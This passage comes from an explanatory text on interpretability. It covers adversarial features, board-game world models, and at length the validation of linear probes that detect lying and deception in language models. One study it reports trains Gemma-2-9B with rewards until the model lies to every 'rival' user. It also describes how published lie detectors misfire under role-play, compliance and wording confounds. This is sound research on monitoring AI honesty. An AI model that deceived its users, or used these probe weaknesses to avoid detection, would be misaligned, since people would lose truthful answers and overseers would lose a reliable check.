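Later experiments narrowed the claim in several ways. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspected that many non-robust features are small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on altered pictures with fixed targets and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the hidden patterns were unrelated to visible ones, the networks should have done no better than chance. The networks scored 22 to 24 per cent on nine classes, where chance is 11 per cent, but only 11 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent. So the hidden and visible patterns overlap somewhat, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak. Where they do overlap, a name like "whiskers" may describe the network's feature better than the pattern's faintness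 suggests.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the hidden patterns are useful to networks that learn in other ways. A network can learn from photographs without any labels, for example by filling in missing patches, by matching two altered copies of the same picture or by removing added noise. They trained networks by each of these methods, and by ordinary training with labels, on pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations and calculated

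relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the constructed pictures ÷ accuracy after training on ordinary pictures

On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the four training methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. The comparison favours training with labels, because they extracted the features from networks trained that way. But non-robust features extracted from the other kinds of network also transferred badly. Adversarial examples likewise transferred poorly between training methods, though they transferred well between different architectures trained with labels.

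This suggests that many non-robust features are artefacts by Buckner's test, which is whether the same feature appears under very different methods. A classifier trained with labels still relies on them, though. An analyst who learns that one network uses a hidden pattern can expect to find it in a second network trained the same way, but should not expect it in one that learned by filling in patches.

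Crawford and colleagues showed that some adversarial examples exploit weak spots in one particular network's weights, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, and involve no useful features. To tell these examples from ones that do involve useful features, they trained four more networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. If an altered dog picture contains the hidden pattern for cats, this average should shift about as much as if a cat had replaced the dog. If the alteration exploits a bug, the average should hardly move. They divided the shift by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes, so 1 means a complete change of class and 0 means no change.

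When attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, 64 per cent of the successful ones scored below 0.1. The figure was 40 per cent at 3/255 and only 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Very small changes therefore work mostly through bugs, and larger ones work almost entirely through features. The 0.1 cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

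Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues deliberately made attacks that worked on only one network, then slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures, the network went back to the correct label for 86 per cent of them. Ordinary attacks still worked 95 per cent of the time after the same changes. An explanation meant for ordinary photographs can therefore mostly ignore bugs, but it has to include non-robust features, because they influence the network's labels on those photographs too.

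### Two vocabularies for one board

The image experiments show that a classifier uses hidden features, but they don't identify any of them. Board games make it easier to identify a feature, because researchers know the exact position after every move and can check whether the activations contain it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "E3" and "D6", with no information about colours, rules or the shape of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of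 the time. A version trained without any games that began on one of the four possible opening squares still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent, which shows that the model hadn't just memorised the games.

The researchers then fitted probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which add up weighted activations, misclassified 20 to 23 per cent of squares depending on the layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer of units, cut the error to 1.7 per cent. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board internally, but not in a simple linear form.

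Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simple linear representation of the board by changing the labels for its squares. Their linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is, classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. In the same comparison, linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75 per cent.

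Black moves first and the players alternate, so the two vocabularies are related as follows.

| Next move | Player to move | A black disc is | A white disc is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Black | mine | theirs |
| 2nd | White | theirs | mine |
| 3rd | Black | mine | theirs |
| 4th | White | theirs | mine |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black or white" and "mine or yours". Let B be 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, let W be 1 when White is to move and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the disc is "mine", meaning it belongs to the player to move, and 0 otherwise. Then M = B XOR W and B = M XOR W. The same equations connect green and grue, with the date in place of the player's turn.

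Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, not on their colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives this as the reason "mine" and "theirs" are more natural labels for the task than "black" and "white". A model that tracked black and white would need one rule for Black's moves and another for White's. "Mine" and "theirs" seem odd to someone watching a game, because an untouched disc switches between them at every move.

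The exclusive-or also explains why the black and white probes did so badly. If the activations contain M and the turn as separate quantities, a linear probe has the same problem as the additive surrogate for grue, and its best fit is to treat black and white as equally likely for every disc. The probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. About half the squares are occupied over a whole game, so the probe would be right about all the empty squares and half the occupied ones. That is 75 per cent of the total, which is where the linear probes for black and white stopped improving. An analyst who tried only those probes might have concluded that the model represented only which squares were occupied.

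To check that the model uses the information the probes detect, both teams edited the activations and observed the effect on its predictions. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations for a square to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it.

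Li, Hopkins and colleagues' more complicated editing method, which relied on the nonlinear probe for black and white, achieved 0.12. Researchers can therefore control the model with either vocabulary, so editing alone doesn't establish which is closer to the model's own. Other evidence favours "mine" and "theirs". Nanda and colleagues found some components that pass on information only about the player's own earlier moves, and others that pass on information only about the opponent's. They also unexpectedly found a direction in the activations for discs that the latest move had flipped, and editing this direction changed the predicted moves too.

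A nearly perfect description of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules when the board is nearly full, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by the player's discs.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the basic finding to seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board layout from these models without supervision, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

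### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Othello involves only a handful of concepts, whereas chess players have developed hundreds. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human just by playing against itself, so if its network contains human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from human games.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility, and defined 116 others, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each concept they fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many stages of training. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to the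 raw input and to random numbers.

Probes could read many concepts clearly, and a lot of these emerged at around the same point early in training. From the tenth layer on, a probe could account for more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A few concepts, many of them to do with pawns, could barely be read from any layer. AlphaZero may still represent these concepts, because the researchers penalised probes for using many activations at once, which makes it harder to read a concept that depends on pieces all over the board.

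McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's score. In twelve of these, the estimate was much better for White than Stockfish's score, and in every one White could take Black's queen. Stockfish works through exchanges of pieces separately before it scores a position, so its formula can leave them out. AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account immediately. Stockfish's score was therefore close to something in the network but not identical to it, and the errors suggest that the difference lay in how immediate captures are counted.

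McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure only correlation. A network might contain something that coincides with a human concept in nearly every position but isn't that concept. The usual check is to change one property and hold the others fixed, but chess often makes this impossible. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Unlike the Othello researchers, McGrath and colleagues didn't edit the network's activations, so their results show that human concepts are present in AlphaZero but not how much its moves depend on them.

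AlphaZero's engineers had also chosen, before training began, to represent pieces as "mine" rather than "black". They always turned the input board to face the player to move and listed that player's pieces first. Every position AlphaZero received therefore included whose pieces were whose, which Othello-GPT had to learn to work out.

In later work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted concepts that were AlphaZero's own and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

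### Measuring how a model extrapolates

Probes and edits reveal what a network has learned and whether the network uses it for its usual task. They don't show which features it will rely on when it has to learn something new from a few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly with a method called an inductive bias probe, which doesn't read activations despite its name. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the rules that fit its data over others that fit equally well. In Goodman's terms, it determines which predicates the learner projects.

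The researchers begin by choosing a description of the world to test, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board they lead to. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1 and use these labels to make a dataset of 100 examples. They fine-tune a copy of the model on it and record the copy's predictions for inputs it hasn't seen. Then they start again with new random labels, 100 times in all. Because the labels are random, there is no correct answer for a state that wasn't in the examples, so they don't measure accuracy. They look at which inputs the copies treat alike:

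respecting state = P(same prediction | two inputs in the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | two inputs in different states)

On both scores, 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. A model that gave every input the same label would respect state perfectly but fail to distinguish any states. A model that extrapolates from the board should do well on both. For example, it should make the same prediction for two move orders that lead to the same position.

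One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on the choice of terms. If two lists of moves with the same player to move lead to the same board in terms of black and white, they also lead to the same board in terms of mine and theirs. Likewise, an analyst who records colour and date will agree with one who records grue and date about which cases are the same. Vafa and colleagues note that the results of ordinary probes do depend on the choice of terms, as the two sets of results for Othello-GPT had shown.

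Their main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits accurately from their geometry, but Isaac Newton found laws that explained the orbits and also applied to other problems. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict where the planets would be next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. They then asked whether the transformer had learned Newton's laws.

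If it had, it should extrapolate from the quantities in Newton's laws (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Instead, after fine-tuning on small datasets built from those quantities, it often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then had a program search for the formula that best summarised the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers instead fitted a simple model to the true masses, positions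 and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

One possible objection to this test is that the network could hardly have learned a planet's mass, which the force depends on, from a list of positions. The simulated planets were far lighter than their suns, and the simulation left out their pull on one another, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on its path. But Vafa and colleagues got nearly the same result with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses do affect the paths. This time the search found a force proportional to m₁ divided by e^r. These formulas aren't necessarily laws that the network follows, since they may just be the program's best attempt to summarise poor predictions. Still, the experiment shows that almost perfect predictions of orbits didn't lead to good predictions of forces.

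The results for Othello were similar. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 for respecting the state of the board and 0.62 for distinguishing states. An untrained copy, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training four other types of network on Othello made them better at treating identical boards alike but worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards that allow the same next moves. To check, they compared pairs of different boards. All the models gave more similar predictions when the two boards had the same legal moves than when they didn't. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the whole board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

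These findings are compatible with the earlier ones about Othello-GPT because they concern the other question about generalisation. Nanda and colleagues showed that a fixed model uses the board to choose its moves, so "mine" and "theirs" are good words for predicting what that model does. Vafa and colleagues examined what a model does after further training, and the set of legal moves predicts this better than the board does. Models with better scores in their study also tended to be better at learning new tasks about the board, such as working out which colour had more discs.

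The method can only test a description that somebody has already thought of. A low score shows that the model doesn't extrapolate from the proposed states, but not what it uses instead. Vafa and colleagues call for ways to construct the right description automatically. Legal moves were a natural guess for a model trained only to predict them. A chatbot goes through several rounds of training with different goals, so an analyst would have many more candidates to test.

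## Checking what a probe for a named concept reads

Researchers who probe a board-game network can use the rules of the game to work out the correct label for every position. No such rules determine whether a chatbot's answer was a lie, so researchers who probe for lying make the labels themselves. They usually prompt a model to behave in two different ways, then label one set of answers honest and the other dishonest. The probe learns whatever separates the two sets, which may not be the concept it is named after.

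### The procedure

To build a linear probe for lying, a researcher defines a lie, collects labelled examples, picks a layer of the network, fits the probe's weights and tests the result. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the test score depends on the probe and its examples as well as on the network.

Lying can be defined in more than one way. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to play a flat-earther, and it says that the Earth is flat. This is a lie if a lie is any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but not if lying requires an intention to mislead. Two lie detectors can therefore classify this answer differently and each be correct by its own definition.

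To collect examples, researchers often tell a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and supply the same statement as its reply in both cases, such as a fact about blue whales. They record the activations over the statement and label them by the instruction. The model wrote neither reply, so the labels record only which instruction it received. *Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on replies with no deceptive intent, such as sarcasm, the beliefs of a medieval peasant, and translations of somebody else's deceptive line. The probes often flagged these replies as deceptive.

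The wording of the instruction matters too. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put identical tasks inside each combination. Probes built from the same wording on different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Probes built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. The wording also affected whether the larger or smaller models in one family seemed more aware of tests. That family had only four models, but the trend for each wording was much the same when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items.

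The choice of layer can reverse a result. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) fitted the same kind of probe one fifth and two thirds of the way through a network. Moving to the later layer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about whether the model was a human or an AI, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on deliberately wrong answers in harmful contexts. Researchers commonly pick the layer where the probe does best on held-out examples from the fitting data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to two published probes, which led to layers 4 and 5 of a very deep network. A probe that succeeds so early may be separating the prompts by their wording.

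The simplest way to fit the probe's weights is to subtract the average activations for the honest answers from the average for the lies. If the lies tend to be longer than the honest answers, the probe will partly measure length.

Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that testing on held-out examples doesn't reveal this problem. Let T be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer, and let N be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 1, since even the second gives every lie at least 1 and every honest answer at most 0.5. But lengthening a short answer without changing whether it is a lie changes only the second score.

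### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave an early warning that a probe's accuracy may come from the probe itself. They fitted probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison they made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

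selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was barely better at grammar but much better at memorising, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Which layer looks best can also depend on whether probes are judged by accuracy or selectivity. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

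Control tasks detect memorisation, but they don't detect a probe that has learned the wrong concept. If every lie in the fitting data is a long answer, a linear probe for length will have high accuracy and may do badly on random labels, just as a good lie detector would. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties of whole sentences, and lying is a property of at least a sentence.

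### One probe with two names

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and which letter stands for which bit changes every time, so a probe can't find the answer just by reading which letter the model is about to output.

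| Person asking | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe and fits it only on conversations with allies, where the model should answer truthfully. In each of these conversations, the prescribed answer matches the secret bit. A second researcher who wants a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore use the same activations and labels and get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

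The two researchers' AUROCs on conversations with rivals must then add up to 1. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit, so switching labels swaps the positive and negative cases. Each pair that AUROC counts is therefore in the right order for one label and the wrong order for the other. For example, suppose two conversations with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.1, and two with bit 0 score 0.9 and 0.15. The conversation with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

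Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it gave a false answer to every rival in the evaluation. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 with rivals, over three training runs. The same probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, which a linear probe couldn't have computed from those two alone, so the activations must have contained it in some more direct form.

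Aliasing doesn't determine which label a probe will track on new cases. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Probes fitted on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth with rivals, although the labels in the fitting data were aliased in the same way.

Jayabahu gives several reasons for caution about the score of 1.000. The mixed fitting set had about 700 examples and the ally set only about 350, and he didn't compare sets of equal size. So the result shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. When he tested this on Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached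 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models he tested on this version deceived rivals reliably.

A second experiment shows that passing a validation test doesn't establish what a probe reads. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. He fitted one probe on conversations with allies under a reference instruction and froze it, then fitted a new probe on conversations with allies under each of the other fourteen instructions. For one of these fourteen, the frozen probe and the new probe both classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly. On conversations with rivals, the frozen probe's AUROC for truth was 0.986 and the new probe's was 0.080, where 0.5 is chance.

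Across all fourteen instructions, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The frozen probe's scores suggest that most of the variation in the refitted probes' scores came from the refitting. A researcher who used only refitted probes might have concluded that some instructions reverse how the model represents truth.

### Labels that usually agree

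A probe for one concept can depend on another even when the labels for the two don't agree on every example. Klein fitted probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90 per cent of the time. He then tested them on reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were about as accurate as the best one, this change moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the average gap between scores for good and bad service. Probes with similar accuracy therefore differed considerably in how much they depended on the opinion of the food. The same was true of probes that told surgeons' biographies from nurses', where changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap.

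These effects came mainly from the choice of examples used to fit the probes. In ordinary product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are about equally common in praise and complaints. When Klein picked examples in which such words usually went with complaints, probes for negative opinions depended on those words. When he picked examples without this correlation, the effect mostly disappeared. It also shrank in the restaurant reviews, although individual scores there still changed when the opinion of the food changed.

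*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a similar problem with probes for whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones when asked to check them, so a probe fitted on correct and incorrect answers might read either correctness or the model's own judgement. Using four models, Lu fitted probes on mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. The tests used correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight comparisons, probes fitted only with correctness labels tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected correct ones.

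Lu selected questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so his results don't show how common such conflicts are. But a probe that follows the model's judgement will miss mistakes that the model judges correct, which are the ones for which a user most needs a separate check.

### Testing lie detectors with role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception on 8,916 responses from three language models. In half the responses, the models answered as ordinary assistants, and in the other half they played one of fifteen characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers counted a response as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant, even if it matched the character's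 beliefs.

Most of the probes did well when each response followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup, true responses always followed an assistant prompt and false ones always followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. To rule this out, the researchers placed the true and false responses after the same character prompt and tested the probes again.

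They also built three tests that set truth against something that usually goes with it:

- For likelihood, they showed the model earlier questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- For persona belief, the prompt described a character who privately believed something false but might not say so.
- For compliance, they asked for answers in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets.

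The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for six of the published probes and the researchers' new probe. A score near 0 means the probe consistently ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
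| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with or without a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
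| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All eight published probes failed at least one of the three tests. Seven scored below chance on compliance, which suggests that they partly measure whether an answer follows instructions. The eighth, based on "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief.

The new probe is also linear and differs mainly in the data used to fit it. The researchers used simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and added questions for which the prompt told the model always to answer incorrectly. They supplied both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. For those questions, the true answer broke the instruction and was very improbable, so the probe couldn't use compliance or likelihood as a substitute for truth. It scored at least 0.900 in both role-play tests on all three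 models.

The perfect scores on the three special tests are less impressive because the researchers designed the fitting data to separate truth from these three rivals. They expect that other rivals remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both responses followed the same character prompt. None of the three rivals explains this failure.

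A probe may also be reading the wording of a reply rather than the named concept. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing something that it has shown it knows. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that flagged every denial as a lie had an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The opposite rule would score 0.084. A standard probe read at one layer scored 0.12, and it could have done this badly just by scoring denials as honest.

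To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." At Llama's middle layer, probes built from honest and deceptive role-play separated the two no better than random directions could. They then built a probe by putting the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. This probe separated lies from honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. It may still partly read the type of question, because a classifier given only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95 per cent of the time.

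### Whether deception is one thing

General lie detectors may fail because "deception" groups together behaviours that have little in common inside a model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this with probes for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. For each type they wrote an honest and a dishonest instruction and fitted a probe to the difference. Using ten datasets of responses from Gemma-2-9B, they compared these probes with a standard one based on a general instruction to be honest or deceptive.

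| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe for every dataset | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for every dataset | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using scores on that same dataset, and the highest of many scores is partly luck. To check whether the differences between probes were only luck, they picked the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It was the best again in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance, so the differences are at least partly real.

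They also generated new examples of each type of deception. The probe for the matching type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 types, but was among the three best probes on only 8. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but a probe's name doesn't reliably indicate which lies it detects best.

The largest gain came on a dataset in which models were under pressure to lie about facts they knew. The AUROC rose from 0.374 with the standard probe to 0.697 with a probe for dishonesty under pressure. Reversing the standard probe's scores would have raised it to 0.626, so most of the gain may come from correcting a probe that ranked answers in the wrong order. In one example, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat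 the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which resembles the compliance problem in the role-play tests.

They also fitted about 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting words. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 per cent. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the instructions would matter just as much if the probes were reading compliance or some other effect of the prompt, so these percentages don't show that the probes read intent.

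Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give the best evidence that the different kinds of lie have something in common. They fitted probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on one kind worked well on the others, but were close to chance on lies told to agree with a user, and on conversations in which the user expected false statements and the researchers counted true ones as lies. A single probe fitted on all of these kinds together did well on each.

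This is consistent with Natarajan and colleagues' results, because the joint probe had labelled examples of every kind of lie it was tested on. Pooling examples of different kinds of lie is not enough by itself. Moustafa and colleagues fitted a probe to a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, but it was not the best choice on any of four datasets of other kinds of lie.

A joint probe's success also doesn't prove that the model has one concept of truth, because a linear probe can add together several cues that each work for one kind of lie. Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction they had found and fitted a new probe, and each new direction still worked across all kinds of lie. But editing the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while editing along the general direction made it slightly worse.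 So the general direction may be useful for detecting false statements without being what the model relies on to produce true ones.

### A checklist for fitting a probe

1. List the rival labels before fitting. Anything that differs between the two sets of examples belongs on the list, including the instruction, the length and wording of the reply, its likelihood, whether it follows orders and whether the model would endorse it. A classifier that sees only the text is a useful check. If it can predict the labels, the probe may be using the same clues.

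2. Make the rivals disagree with the target in the fitting data. For a truth probe, this means including true answers that break an instruction as well as true answers that follow one. It also means including labelled lies, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. If the data are already fixed, the researcher can still choose among several probes by testing them on examples where the labels conflict. In Klein's experiments, this reduced the influence of the rival label wherever the usual choice of probe was sensitive to it, and lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. The chosen probe also has to work on ordinary examples, because one that simply reads the rival label in reverse would get every conflicting case right.

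3. Keep one frozen probe across conditions and report its scores beside those of refitted probes. Neither is always the better measure. One of Jayabahu's mixed probes, frozen after fitting on the game with a stated bit, fell to 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe generally can't be carried over to a different model, because its weights apply to one network's activations. For comparisons between models, Noël recommends fitting probes with many different wordings. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking of models, he estimated the reliability of a single wording at 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

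## Testing a surrogate built on human-chosen features

A surrogate's labels are the model's own outputs, so the analyst doesn't have to decide which answers were lies, but still has to choose the features that describe each case. The surrogate can fail because a feature is missing, the rule has the wrong form, or the new cases are unlike the old ones.

### Fitting the rule and testing it

Suppose a company wants to predict which messages its chatbot will refuse. An analyst proposes three features: whether a message contains a threat, whether it quotes somebody else, and whether it asks for practical help. The analyst writes instructions for coding each feature that are clear enough for two people to code the same message the same way. Ideally, the analyst should do both before looking at any refusals, because features picked afterwards may fit the collected messages only by luck.

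The analyst then runs the chatbot several times on each message, since its answers vary, and records how often it refuses. Next, the analyst fits a simple rule to these rates. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total into a probability of refusal. The weights serve as the explanation. A large positive weight on "contains a threat" means the chatbot refuses threatening messages more often, other things being equal.

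The analyst then tests the rule on held-out messages, keeping all rewordings of a message on the same side of the split. Otherwise the surrogate can score well on a test message because it was fitted to a near copy.

The analyst should next test the rule on shifted cases that resemble the company's intended use. If the company plans to offer the chatbot to law firms, for example, the analyst should use legal documents. When nobody knows what will change, the analyst can leave out one kind of message at a time, such as court reports or fiction, fit the rule to the rest and test it on the kind left out. If the analyst adjusts the rule after seeing these results, the shifted messages have become fitting data, so the adjusted rule needs to be tested on new shifted messages.

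### How LIME divides an input

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, helped popularise surrogates. It explains one output at a time. For a photograph, it typically divides the picture into patches of similar colour, greys out random patches and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a linear rule to the classifier's scores, with copies closer to the original counting more. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in that rule.

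This explanation depends on how the software divides the picture. If one patch contains a wolf's paws and the snow around them, LIME can't show which the classifier responds to. If the patches are much smaller, greying out a few of them leaves plenty of snow, so each patch may seem unimportant.

The same thing happens with text. Suppose a classifier scores how positive a restaurant review is, and gives "The food was not bad" 0.8. Without "not" the score is 0.1, without "bad" it is 0.4, and without either word it is 0.5. If these four versions count equally, a linear rule with one weight per word gives "not" a weight of +0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0. A reader would conclude that "bad" makes no difference, although adding it to "The food was" lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1. If the software treats "not bad" as a single part, that part gets a weight of +0.3, which is accurate for the phrase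 but doesn't predict the effect of "bad" alone.

### Choices between options with four attributes

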